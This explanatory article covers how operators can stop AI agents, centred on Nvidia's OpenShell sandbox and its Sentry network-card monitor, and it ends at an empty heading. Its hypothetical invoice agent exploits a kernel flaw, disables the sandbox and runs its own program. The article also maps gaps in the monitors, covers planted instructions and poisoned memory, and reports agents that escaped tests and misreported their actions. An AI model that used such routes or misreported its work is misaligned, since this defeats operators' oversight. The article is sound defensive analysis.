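# Hardware-level kill switches for AI agents: what network-based monitoring of agent access to models can and cannot do

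## What it means to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly asking a language model what to do next and then carrying out the answer. The best-known kind is the coding agent, which reads files, writes and runs programs, and types commands. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, date the first coding agents to around 2023 and their wide use to early 2025. They cite an estimate that spending on AI coding applications was running at $34 billion a year by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

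An AI agent that holds passwords and sends commands to other computers can do damage, so its operator (the organisation that runs it) needs a way to halt it. Journalists and lawmakers call this a "kill switch", but they use the term loosely. USA Today describes it as a catch-all for any software or hardware guardrail that prevents or disrupts unwanted action by an agent. The version that the chipmaker Nvidia announced in September 2026, as part of a safety platform, was a watchdog on separate hardware that can quarantine an agent (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026). A bill in Congress uses the same term for the power to switch off a company's model for all its customers. These actions leave different things running.

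### One step of an agent's work

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send an email without the harness, an ordinary program that keeps track of the task, calls the model in a loop and runs the tools specified in the model's output. A tool is any operation the harness can perform, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists other parts of a harness, including a component that selects which accumulated text goes back to the model, a memory, and retry logic that can switch to another model when a call fails. Many tools need credentials, which are the keys, passwords and tokens that prove to a service that a request is authorised.

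*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how one such harness, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, works. When a user asks it to add a diagram to a project's README file, for example, the harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools, a description of the folder it is working in and the user's request. It sends the prompt to a server in a web request, with a credential in the header. The server runs the model on the prompt, a step called inference, and streams back the result.

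That result is either a message to the user or a tool call, here an instruction to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the expanded prompt back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model returns a message with no tool call.

An agent needs a fresh answer from the model every round, so blocking the model's server stops the next step. The task so far remains intact, though, because the Codex harness keeps the conversation history and sends it with each request instead of relying on the server to remember it. The server's address is also a setting, and Bolin notes that the harness works with any server that follows the same protocol.

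### What the request passes through

The host is the computer that runs the harness, together with its operating system. Its traffic leaves through a network card, which on most machines is a fairly simple device that the host controls. A data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with a second computer on it. That computer runs its own software, and the host's traffic has to pass through it. If an agent takes over the host's operating system, the DPU should in principle still be out of its reach. Nvidia's watchdog, Sentry, runs on a DPU, which NVIDIA (2026) places on the machine's only path to the model.

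Requests to commercial models are normally encrypted with TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". A device in the network path can detect which machines are exchanging data, when, and how much, but it cannot read the requests. An operator who wants to read them installs a proxy, a relay that decrypts the agent's connection, can inspect each request, and either blocks it or forwards it to the model's server over a second encrypted connection. Engineers call this TLS termination. It works only if the software on the host accepts the proxy's digital certificate as genuine, so the operator has to arrange this beforehand.

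Out-of-band monitoring means watching a system from separate hardware, or over a separate channel, that the system does not control. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a strict form of it for testing agents. The monitor collects tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It never queries the agent or writes its findings anywhere the agent could read them, because an agent that detects monitoring may change its behaviour. A monitor that only receives copies of the traffic can raise an alarm, but something else, either in the traffic's path or in control of the machine, has to stop the agent.

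### Five places to cut

Suppose a company runs an agent to tidy its customer records, and the agent starts copying them to a server outside the company. By the time anyone notices, it has launched a separate program to do the copying, handed part of the work to a second agent on another machine, and scheduled another run for midnight. The operator now has five things to act on.

The most obvious thing to stop is the agent's process, the running harness. Killing it ends the loop, so the harness sends no more requests to the model and makes no more tool calls. The copying program, the second agent and the midnight job all carry on. Lu warns of these leftovers and of a worse one, a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so that killing the agent sets the task off. Lu proposes keeping a record of everything the agent starts or delegates, stored out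 of the agent's reach. A shutdown controller uses the record to cancel the related work, disabling any such trigger before it stops the agent. An independent checker then looks for anything still running.

Even the harness's own stop command can fail to stop an agent's actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that none fully delivered what its stop controls imply. In some cases, a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out.

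Cutting the connection to the model leaves the harness running but without new instructions. It will finish any tool call it has already received. The copying program doesn't need the model, so the records keep leaving the building. But the agent can no longer choose new steps, so if the copying program hits an error, no model can work around it. When an agent is dangerous because it keeps finding new routes, this is a large part of what the operator wants. The second agent stops only if its requests go through the same block. A harness with model switching can try a different provider if it can reach one.

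Cutting all network access does stop the copying, since the data can no longer get out. It also cuts the agent off from its model if the model runs on a remote server. Security staff call this quarantine when they also preserve the evidence of what the agent did. A program on the host can still alter or delete files there, and so can an agent whose model runs on the same machine. Running the model locally is possible with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Cutting access also doesn't bring back records that have already been sent out. Lu notes more generally that a shutdown cannot necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information sent outside.

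Cancelling an agent's credentials (revocation) leaves the agent running, but services refuse its requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal and technical infrastructure around agents, would make revocation invalidate every credential derived from the cancelled one, including those of sub-agents. In the example, the second agent would then also lose access to the customer database. A service starts refusing requests only once the revocation reaches it or the credential expires. The agent needs no company credential to copy files already on disk to an outside server that accepts them.

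Revoking an agent does not necessarily remove it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from deleting its identity, and warns that an identity left in place may keep its registration and trust relationships and so remain a dormant threat. A request to a commercial model usually carries a key, as it does in Codex, so the provider can cut off access to its model by cancelling the key, wherever the harness is running.

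The last resort is to cut the power or otherwise disable the hardware. Cutting the power stops the harness, the copying program and any local model together. It also stops everything else on the machine and wipes its working memory, which may hold evidence. The second agent, on its other machine, is unaffected, and the midnight job may still be on the disk when someone turns the power back on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more elaborate version in which AI chips would run only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would cut off the computing power, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

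With any of the five, a sudden stop can do harm. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares the problem to that of process plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so operators have to shut things down in order. The same problem arises with an agent that is halfway through moving a database or that runs part of a physical system. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* accepts that the safe state may be controlled operation for physical systems and systems that must stay available. Lu proposes that a trusted replacement take over any essential service before the agent stops.

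### From one agent to the whole internet

The difficulty of stopping an AI agent depends on how much has to be shut down. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a kill switch "could be trivially easy" at the level of a building or a data centre, where it would mean pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access. The newspaper reported that a global kill switch might go as far as shutting down the internet.

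For a single agent, Vermeer's remark seems right, provided the operator knows which processes, machines and accounts the agent is using. Commercial products can already stop agents at this scale and larger. Axios reported that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. The company-wide setting is useful when nobody can tell which agent is at fault, but it also halts agents that were doing nothing wrong.

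Vermeer pointed out that shutting off a data centre stops all the work in it and exposes the company to liability and angry customers. If the people who control the switch are not liable for the damage caused by failing to use it, they may have no rational reason ever to use it.

A switch at a model provider reaches much further, because it affects every customer whose agents depend on the model. A provider has already shut off models this way, though in response to a government order about access, not a runaway agent. Perez recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access returned only on July 1.

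The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require finer control. Large providers would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the technology down altogether. By default the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. An order to one provider would not stop an agent running on another company's model.

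Beyond the providers, the only place left to stop agents is the internet as a whole, and nobody can switch that off. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, called a universal AI switch "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally.

People who work on the problem disagree about where to put the effort, and three views recur. Nvidia holds that enforcement belongs underneath the agent, in infrastructure and ultimately in hardware that the agent cannot alter; its rule for the layers of the system is "Above proposes; below decides." Others would work through accounts and providers. Brian Trzupek and Jim Sherlock, of the security companies DigiCert and ProCircular respectively, both told IT Brew that each agent should have its own identity with limited permissions, which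 Trzupek would revoke when necessary and Sherlock would tie to credentials that expire. Lieu and Moran's bill places the duty on the companies that supply the models. The third view is that no switch is complete, because an agent can change models and its work can spread over many machines. Perez, who shares this view, wants to be able to stop an agent at several sites at once and to have a plan for when the stop fails.

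## How a software sandbox limits what an agent can do

One reason to enforce limits underneath an agent is that instructions and training influence what it tries to do but don't limit what it can do. An operator can write "never delete customer records" into the agent's instructions, and the company behind the model can train it to refuse destructive requests. Both make a deletion less likely, but if the agent tries one anyway and has a password that permits deletions, the records will be deleted.

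NVIDIA uses "behavioural controls" for the instructions, the model's safeguards and the harness's checks, and "infrastructure controls" for restrictions built into the agent's surroundings. The distinction matters more as companies run more agents. If a model ignores a particular instruction once in every 10,000 steps, a company whose agents take a million steps a week should expect about 100 violations a week. Better training might cut that to ten, but nobody could predict when those ten would happen. If the agents lack permission to take the prohibited action, and the environment works as intended, every attempt fails.

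Nvidia objects to putting hard rules in the harness, even though every tool call goes through it, because people build harnesses to be changed. In DeepSeek Harness, for example, developers can replace core behaviours with plugins, so there is no guarantee that rules set there will stay in place. The checks in a harness also rest on assumptions about how models behave, which go out of date as models improve. Khan found unreliable stop controls, which are another reason to doubt that a harness can enforce hard rules.

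Nvidia has four other rules besides the one that the layers above propose and the layers below decide. Operators should keep the authoritative policy where the agent can't edit it. They should check every effect, down to individual file operations and network requests. Credentials and permissions should be narrow, short-lived and easy to revoke. Each agent should run in isolation, so that operators can quickly revoke its access, recover from damage and still have a record of what happened.

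The sandbox also has to exist before the agent starts. If it were a tool for the harness to call, the agent could choose not to call it. So Nvidia has the orchestrating software create the sandbox first, then start the harness inside it, along with its plugins and tools. Sub-agents get their own sandboxes with limited permissions. A monitoring system that scores agents for suspicious behaviour may tighten these limits but never loosen them, because otherwise an agent could gain access by appearing to behave well.

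Nvidia sketches four profiles, with limits that depend on the agent's work. A coding agent working on disposable data gets no production credentials and a restricted network. If it also needs approved outside services, it gets a short-lived identity, masked data and a cap on spending. An agent that changes live systems gets access for one task at a time, with independent checks and a person's approval for high-impact actions. The strictest profile is for frontier models, models running without their usual safeguards, and exercises in which an agent plays the attacker. It blocks all communication that the operator has not expressly allowed and quarantines the agent automatically.

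Nvidia accepts that agents also need behavioural controls. Any useful agent has permission to do some things that could go wrong, and within those permissions only its training, instructions and harness steer it.

### OpenShell and its parts

OpenShell is Nvidia's open-source sandbox for agents. Nvidia said at the launch in March 2026 that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run inside it without changes to their code. The sandbox holds the harness and everything the harness starts. A supervisor checks outgoing requests and handles credentials. A gateway manages the sandboxes across an organisation and sends them their policies, which operators write as text files. A policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy grants more than the organisation allows.

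NVIDIA appears to have moved the supervisor out of the sandbox since the early versions. In the June 2026 developer guide, the supervisor ran inside each sandbox, started before the agent and launched it as a restricted child process. By October, NVIDIA (2026) described a supervisor that runs "completely separate to the sandbox". The location matters for any claim to enforce rules outside the agent, because a supervisor in the same container is less protected if the agent breaks through its restrictions.

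The software is young. NVIDIA's current documentation lists version 0.1.7 as the latest and says that releases have followed a stable schedule since 0.1. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* gives the release date of 0.1.7 as November 3, 2026. The gateway began refusing to start without operator-configured authentication in 0.1.6, released a week earlier.

A week after the release of 0.1.7, Nvidia announced that it was donating OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that looks after open-source infrastructure software. Barkley (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell. The project enters the foundation at the earliest stage, which is confusingly also called Sandbox. The foundation defines this stage as being for experimental projects "not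 yet widely tested in production" (CNCF, *Building secure AI agent infrastructure with OpenShell*, 2026).

### What the kernel blocks

A program can open a file or start another program only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a request known as a system call. OpenShell applies its most basic restrictions there, using features built into Linux. Landlock confines a program to a list of folders, some of them read-only, and seccomp blocks dangerous system calls. OpenShell also runs the agent as an ordinary user and blocks the usual ways of becoming an administrator.

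The kernel applies these restrictions to every process in the sandbox, including code the agent has just written. The copying program in the customer-records example would therefore have started under the same limits as the agent that launched it, and could have sent the records only to addresses on the agent's list.

OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates a sandbox. The operator can change them only by destroying the sandbox and building another, so nobody can persuade the operator to loosen them during a task.

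The strength of the protection depends on the host. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* listed seccomp as required but Landlock only as recommended. If the kernel lacks the necessary version of Landlock, an operator can set OpenShell either to refuse to create a sandbox or to use whatever the kernel supports. With the second setting, file restrictions on an old kernel could be weaker than the policy suggests. Another safeguard, which gives an administrator inside the container only an ordinary user's rights on the host, was off by default in June. NVIDIA had not verified that this safeguard worked with the software that gives containers access to NVIDIA graphics chips.

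### The only way out

Each sandbox has a private network whose only exit leads to a proxy. Most programs have a proxy setting, but a program that ignores it still cannot bypass the proxy, because its traffic has no other way out.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes how a proxy checks network requests. The proxy intercepts the connection and identifies the program that opened it. It then passes the destination, the port (the numbered channel on the receiving machine) and the program to a policy engine, which looks for a matching rule. The proxy allows the connection if there is a match, and otherwise blocks and logs it. A new sandbox with no network rules can't reach any outside service.

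Separate rules for each program are useful because a sandbox contains many programs, and an operator may want only one of them to reach, say, a code repository. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy identifies a program by getting its location from the kernel, rather than from the program itself, and computing a fingerprint of the file the first time the program connects. If someone later replaces the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection. A rule that lets any program use an address removes this protection.

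Filtering by destination alone is often too coarse, because reading a customer's record and deleting it may involve the same program and the same server. Web requests also carry a method, such as GET to read, POST to create or DELETE to delete, and a path that identifies the record. The proxy has to terminate TLS to see these, so OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and installs it where the software inside looks for trusted certificates. The operator can then allow GET requests and block DELETE requests to the same service.

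As of the June 2026 documentation, two settings determine whether this finer check blocks anything. If the operator doesn't specify the type of traffic for an address, the proxy checks only the destination, port and program, and allows any request that passes. If the operator does write rules for methods and paths, the default mode is "audit", in which the proxy logs violations but still forwards them. Nvidia recommends starting in this mode to find out what an agent normally does, then switching to "enforce". This is a sensible way to avoid breaking software, but the rules don't block violations until the operator makes the switch.

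### Keys and model calls

An agent that has read a password can copy it, print it in a log or send it to another agent. OpenShell avoids this by giving the agent a placeholder to use in requests as if it were a real key. The supervisor substitutes the real key only after checking the destination and whether the sandbox may use that credential there, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*. A stolen placeholder is useless outside the sandbox. This protects the account less than it protects the key, because the agent can still use the key for anything the policy permits while it has access.

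Requests to the model can go the same way. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* described a set-up in which the harness calls a local address, inference.local, instead of the provider's server. OpenShell removes any credential in the request, adds the real one, replaces the requested model's name with that of the operator's chosen model, and forwards the request. Every sandbox on a gateway shares the same provider and model, and changes to these or to the provider's credential reach running sandboxes within about five seconds by default. An operator should therefore be able to cut off all those agents' access to the model at once, in software, without touching their processes.

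It works only for requests that take this route. If the network policy also lists another model provider's address, OpenShell treats a call to that provider like any other outbound request.

This arrangement has since changed for many users. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* described the routes used by NemoClaw, a package that installs agents together with OpenShell. Most new set-ups call the provider's own address with a placeholder key, and OpenShell checks the destination, program and path before supplying the real one. Each sandbox now has its own provider, so switching one to a different company does not affect the others. Some local models and custom servers still use the shared inference.local route.

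### Changing the rules while the agent runs

Unlike the file rules, network rules can change in a running sandbox. When an agent requests an address not on its list, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to the operator, who can approve it. Salesforce has connected this step to Slack, where people can approve or reject an agent's requests, according to The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026).

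Letting a person approve new addresses makes the system practical, since few operators can list in advance every address an agent will need. It also lets permissions grow, because an approved address stays on the list until someone destroys the sandbox, even if the agent needed it only once. A person who sees fifty requests a day will probably read the last of them less carefully than the first.

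The policy prover addresses part of this problem. An operator sets a boundary, such as "no agent may write to this repository", and the prover checks whether a proposed policy could ever allow an action that crosses it. The prover either establishes that the policy allows no such action or outputs a specific one for the reviewer to examine.

Nvidia tested whether agents could get past the checks. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that challenger agents spent ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions trying to get write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and wrongly approved one, a malformed proposal that contained write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active, and no agent wrote to the repository.

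The result fits Nvidia's argument well. A reviewer that was right more than 99 percent of the time still made an important mistake, which a fixed check caught. But the company that makes the product ran the test, which lasted nine hours and had a single target. It tested whether agents could obtain a permission they should not have, not whether they could break the sandbox itself or do harm with permissions they already had.

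OpenShell also logs the connections it allows and denies. The supervisor sends these logs to the gateway, so they survive if the agent damages its own sandbox.

### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to read suppliers' invoices and enter them into an online accounting service. In plain words, its policy might be:

- The agent may read the invoice folder, and the programs it needs to run. It may read and write one scratch folder. It may open nothing else.
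- Everything in the sandbox runs as an ordinary user.
- Apart from its model, the agent may connect only to the accounting service. There it may look up suppliers and create draft bills. OpenShell blocks every other request to the service.
- OpenShell holds the key to the accounting service and attaches it only to permitted requests.
- Requests to the model go to one model at one provider.

The agent starts work and, over an afternoon, attempts five things.

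1. It opens an invoice for £9,400. The file is in the right folder, so the kernel allows it.
2. It looks for a login key in the user's home folder, perhaps because an earlier step failed and it is searching for another way in. The kernel refuses. It would also refuse a script that the agent had written for the purpose.
3. It tries to upload the invoice to a free website that converts scanned documents into text. The motive is harmless, but the site is not on the list. The proxy blocks the connection and asks the operator, who ought to say no, since the invoice is confidential.
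4. It asks the accounting service to change the supplier's bank details. The program and the destination are both correct, but no rule allows this method on this path, and the agent gets an error. If the operator had left the rules in audit mode, the change would have gone through.
5. It creates a draft bill for £94,000. OpenShell checks the request, attaches the real key and sends it on.

Two of the five pass, and one of those is a mistake. The agent may have misread a decimal point, or somebody may have hidden an instruction in the invoice. OpenShell cannot detect the mistake because its rules for an ordinary web service cover the method and the path, which are the same for a wrong bill as for a correct one.

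The company protects against the fifth action by choosing a policy that lets the agent create only drafts, so a person still has to approve the bill before any money moves. Nvidia's profile for agents that change live systems calls for this kind of check.

### What a working sandbox lets through

The draft bill is a small example of a general limit. NVIDIA acknowledges that infrastructure controls apply the approved policy consistently, but "Policy can still be wrong". A policy may be too broad because the operator misunderstood the service or because somebody approved a request that should have been refused. The prover helps only if the operator has given it the right boundary to check.

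A policy can also correctly restrict an agent's requests and still allow harm, because the operator doesn't control what the service does in response. Nvidia lists this among the common gaps in agent security, giving the examples of an allowed service that moves data or starts new computing resources. In the invoice case, the accounting service might email a copy of each draft to the supplier. An agent that pasted another customer's details into the notes field would then have sent them outside the company using only permitted requests. The prover can show that the agent can only create drafts, but it doesn't model what the accounting service does with them.

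In its June security guide, NVIDIA says that every allowed address is a possible route for a leak. That position is more defensible than its claim, made while OpenShell was in early preview, that even a compromised agent could not leak private data.

The security company Trend Micro published a critique after the March launch. It praised the basic design, especially that an agent's actions are judged in a layer the agent cannot influence. It mainly objected that OpenShell cannot interpret what agents send to tools and to each other. Much of that traffic uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If the policy allows an agent to contact a billing tool, OpenShell passes the message along even when its instruction came from an attacker earlier in the chain.

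Nvidia has since narrowed this gap. According to the company's current description, OpenShell can inspect MCP traffic and allow a read while blocking a write through the same service. That would stop an agent with read-only access from issuing a payment, but it would not reveal that a permitted payment came from a planted instruction. Trend Micro describes this as a limit of scope, and says that expecting OpenShell to catch it is like expecting a network firewall to catch an attack on a database. It recommends a separate tool that checks the content of each action. Trend Micro has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security software, but the fifth invoice action suggests that the conclusion is correct.

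Trend Micro also found no defence against poisoned memory. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker who plants a false note today may affect a decision a month later, when the logs no longer show where the note came from. In the invoice case, the note might say that a certain supplier's bills are always ten times the printed amount. Nvidia's approach treats the agent as untrusted from the start instead of trying to detect poisoning, so a poisoned agent has the same permissions as a healthy one and still can't change the bank details. That may well be enough for an agent limited to drafts, but it probably isn't for one that administers a production database, because those permissions allow more damage.

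Trend Micro's remaining objection is that OpenShell offers no cryptographic proof that the model running in the sandbox is the one the organisation tested and approved. The operator has to trust the process that installed it. Choosing a remote model by name in OpenShell doesn't solve this, because the provider decides what runs under that name. The file and network rules hold whichever model is running, but the behavioural controls may not, because a substituted model may lack the training that the operator was relying on.

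These limits work only if the agent can't escape the sandbox, and both people and AI agents have escaped from sandboxes before. When OpenShell runs a sandbox as a container, the agent shares a kernel with the host, and an agent that took control of that kernel could switch off the restrictions that depend on it. OpenShell can instead put each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which adds a barrier but is still software on the same computer. Nvidia designed Sentry, which runs on the network card, to keep monitoring from outside that computer.

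## How a processor on the network card watches agents and cuts them off

An agent that takes over the host's operating system can stop OpenShell's supervisor, rewrite the policy or start programs outside any sandbox. Ordinary security software has the same weakness. NVIDIA points out that such software runs on the machine it protects, so an attacker who controls the machine can tamper with it or switch it off. An attacker who controls the kernel can also deceive the software, for example by hiding a malicious program from the list of running programs.

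Nvidia's own software has had flaws that let programs out of a container. In 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical one in the toolkit that gives containers access to Nvidia's graphics chips. Kerravala (2026) observes in *Nvidia built the AI factory* that Nvidia's code sits under nearly every AI workload, so such a flaw puts the whole industry at risk. The operator also can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. NVIDIA (2026) notes that some of the agents that broke out of test environments earlier in the year misreported their actions.

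Nvidia therefore adds a second guard, Sentry, on the DPU, where the agent shouldn't be able to reach it unless the card has an exploitable flaw. The operator can send rules to Sentry through a separate network port. Nvidia still regards the sandbox as essential. OpenShell can stop an agent from deleting a file on the host's disk, which a guard on the network card can't do.

### Where the card sits

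Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, said that "agents can think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField." Rubin, Nvidia's current graphics chip, runs the models. Vera, a general-purpose processor, runs the harness, the agent's tools and OpenShell. BlueField-4 is the DPU that runs Sentry.

The network card makes a good checkpoint because the harness and the model are on different machines. Each round of the agent's loop therefore sends a request out through the card and brings an answer back through it. If the harness and model shared a machine, the agent's requests might never touch the network. The model doesn't have to be on a Rubin chip or even in the same building. NVIDIA's architecture diagram places the BlueField-4 between the agent and its tools, and between the agent and models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

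Nvidia's claim that the card sits on the machine's only path to the model applies to particular hardware. The company builds a BlueField-4 into every compute and storage unit of its Vera Rubin systems, including the units that hold Vera processors without graphics chips. According to the technology integrator WWT, each unit with graphics chips contains two Vera processors, four Rubin graphics chips, one BlueField-4 and four other network cards, called "SuperNICs", for fast traffic between graphics chips.

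Nvidia's Astra feature connects the BlueField-4 to the SuperNICs so that it can set their rules too. Nvidia says this gives the DPU control of all network traffic into and out of the unit "for the first time". In an ordinary server with a BlueField card in one slot and a plain network card in another, traffic could still bypass the BlueField through the second card unless the operator disabled that card.

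### What happens to a request

Suppose the invoice agent comes across another scan it can't read. The operator has already refused to let it use a free website that converts scans into text. This time the agent finds and uses a flaw in the host's kernel to gain administrator access, then turns off OpenShell's restrictions. It starts uploading the invoice folder to the website, and no software on the host will stop it.

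The upload still has to leave through the network card, where Sentry's gateway, DOCA Tower, intercepts it. (DOCA is Nvidia's software platform for its network hardware.) Nvidia built Tower on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy. Tower is a transparent proxy, so programs on the host need no special setting to use it. The card passes the agent's connection to Tower even though the agent addressed the upload to the website.

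Tower terminates TLS to read the request, but an agent with administrator rights could stop it from reading the upload by using a program that rejects Tower's certificate. The destination's network address would still be visible, and a rule that blocks unlisted addresses would still apply.

Tower next checks the request with Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rule engine that keeps rules separate from the program that enforces them. Tower sends OPA a description of the request, such as its destination, method and path. OPA evaluates the rules and returns a decision, which Tower carries out. The invoice company's rules might allow only the model's provider and the accounting service as destinations, so Tower would block the upload to the website.

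OpenShell's proxy would have made the same decision if the agent hadn't disabled it. The second check is useful because it runs on a computer the agent doesn't control. It doesn't protect the company from a bad policy, though. If the operator gives both checks the same rules, the mistaken draft bill for £94,000 passes both.

Some customers will probably use the same policies for both OpenShell and Sentry. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business operations, has a system called AI Passport that carries an organisation's policies to both, according to NVIDIA. A shared policy saves the operator from maintaining two sets of rules that may become inconsistent, but an error in it affects both systems.

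Tower also inspects the traffic coming back from the model. The model's answer contains the next tool call, so a gateway that reads answers could in principle block a dangerous step before the harness receives it, whereas a sandbox can block the step only when the harness attempts it.

### Checking which program sent it

Rules about destinations don't stop an unapproved program from contacting an approved address. Suppose the agent, still an administrator, writes its own program to send requests to the accounting service. On the network, these could look the same as requests from the approved program. The host can't be trusted to identify which program sent them, because the agent now controls what the host reports.

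DOCA Argus, the part of Sentry that examines the host's memory, does so without the host's help. It uses direct memory access, a standard feature that lets a device such as a network card read a computer's memory without going through the processor. To interpret the raw data, Argus identifies the host's Linux kernel version, then applies a map of where that version keeps its records of running programs, open files and network connections. It compares each program's fingerprint with the fingerprints of the software that belongs in the container.

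NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, in an edition for an earlier version, lists the alerts that Argus can raise. The most relevant here is "Foreign Binary Executed", which means that a program has run that was not in the original container, or that someone has changed since. Argus also raises alerts for:

- a process in a hidden state
- a program started from an unexpected folder or with unexpected options
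- a process that takes its input from a remote connection, a common way for attackers to control a machine
- a connection that carries more than a set amount of data.

The agent's homemade program should set off the "foreign binary" alert, and a large upload might set off the last one.

Tower's rules can use these findings. The operator can allow requests to the accounting service only if they come from a container that has the right fingerprint and is running unaltered programs from an approved list. A filter that checked only the destination and the method would have let the homemade program's requests through.

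This should work well for an invoice agent, which runs the same few programs every day. It suits a coding agent less well, because writing and running new programs is part of the job. The operator would have to either exempt new programs or deal with a stream of alerts. The fingerprint check can also miss a script. If an agent writes one in Python, for example, the program that runs is the Python interpreter, which may well be on the approved list. Argus also checks the options a program starts with, but that helps only if the agent's normal commands are predictable.

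According to the guide, Argus scans at intervals that the operator sets, so it could miss a program that starts and finishes between two scans. The version of Argus it describes supported only x86 processors, the design that Intel and AMD use, whereas Vera uses the Arm design. By June 2026, Argus supported both x86 and Arm.

Argus reports what it finds but doesn't block anything. In notes on Nvidia's BlueField-4 storage product, Lockwood contrasts Argus with two companion tools that can block what they intercept, DOCA Vault for file traffic and DOCA Flow for network traffic.

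Vault works on files that the host keeps on networked storage. The card presents this storage to the host as a local drive, so every attempt to open, read or write a file passes through the card. Vault uses information from Argus to identify the program making each attempt. If the company had set Vault to let only the approved invoice reader open the invoice folder, the agent's homemade program would have had no invoices to upload. Vault wouldn't protect files on a disk inside the host.

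### Looking for drift from the task

Sentry also uses AI models to classify the agent's communications and detect behavioural drift, meaning activity that departs from the agent's task. These models are meant to catch problems that the operator didn't write a rule for. The invoice agent is an easy case because, before it attacked the kernel, its requests to the model would probably have contained kernel version numbers and attempts at exploit code, which have no place in a job about invoices. The requests went from an approved program to an approved model, so they broke no rule about programs or destinations, but a classifier might have flagged them.

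An operator can run the classifiers inline or out of band. An inline classifier holds each request until its check is finished, so it can stop the first bad request, but it also delays all the good ones. If the check took a fifth of a second, an agent that made 300 requests for a task would lose a minute. An out-of-band classifier works on a copy of the traffic and causes no delay, but by the time it raises an alarm, the request has already been sent on.

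The classifiers can also run on other machines. In June, Nvidia described a setup where BlueField sends its data to systems with graphics chips for analysis, and the results are used to update the rules on the card. Larger models could then do the classifying, but this would require more hardware and another trip across the network.

A classifier can miss harmful activity or flag harmless activity. If it can trigger a quarantine by itself, false alarms will halt agents that were working properly. An operator might sensibly reserve automatic quarantine for clear violations, and respond to suspicious classifications by alerting a person or tightening the agent's permissions. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia"), a German report on the system, leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent every kind of unwanted activity, and adds that much depends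 on how operators configure the policies.

### The quarantine and the record

Sentry can block a single request or cut the agent off. A block might be enough if a healthy agent has tried an address that isn't on its list. But in the invoice agent's case, an unknown program is running outside the sandbox, and the operator can no longer trust anything on the host.

DOCA Flow, the network tool that Lockwood mentions, is a library for programming filters into the card's network hardware. These filters use addresses, port numbers and the state of each connection, so they work on encrypted traffic without decrypting it. A quarantine needs only a simple filter that discards all traffic to and from the agent. The agent's upload stops, even if it was partly complete. Its next request to the model gets no answer, so the agent can't choose another step.

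When Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent, as NVIDIA puts it, the card stops the agent's traffic. The harness and its programs may keep running on the host, in this case with administrator rights.

The operator also has to decide how much to quarantine. Containers share the host's kernel, so an agent that has taken over the kernel may control the other containers too, and could send data that seems to come from one of them. Blocking only the invoice agent's connections might therefore not be enough. The safe response is to isolate the whole machine, but this halts every other agent on it. Running each sandbox in its own virtual machine reduces this problem.

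Throughout, Sentry records the agent's activity and stores the record on the BlueField-4, so an agent that wipes the host's disk doesn't destroy the evidence. The record is tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it are detectable, and the card can attest to its readings, giving cryptographic evidence of which device produced them. Investigators can compare the requests that Tower handled with the programs that Argus found running at the time.

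The data can also go to a company's existing security systems, which is important if one attack involves several machines. According to the older edition of the Argus guide, this export was off by default, and the operator had to supply an address for it.

A person can also start the cut-off. Nvidia says a company using ServiceNow's AI Passport can revoke an agent's access in both software and hardware "within seconds". That is slower than the milliseconds Nvidia quotes for automatic quarantine, but fast compared with the time someone needs to notice a problem and decide what to do.

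### What the performance figures measure

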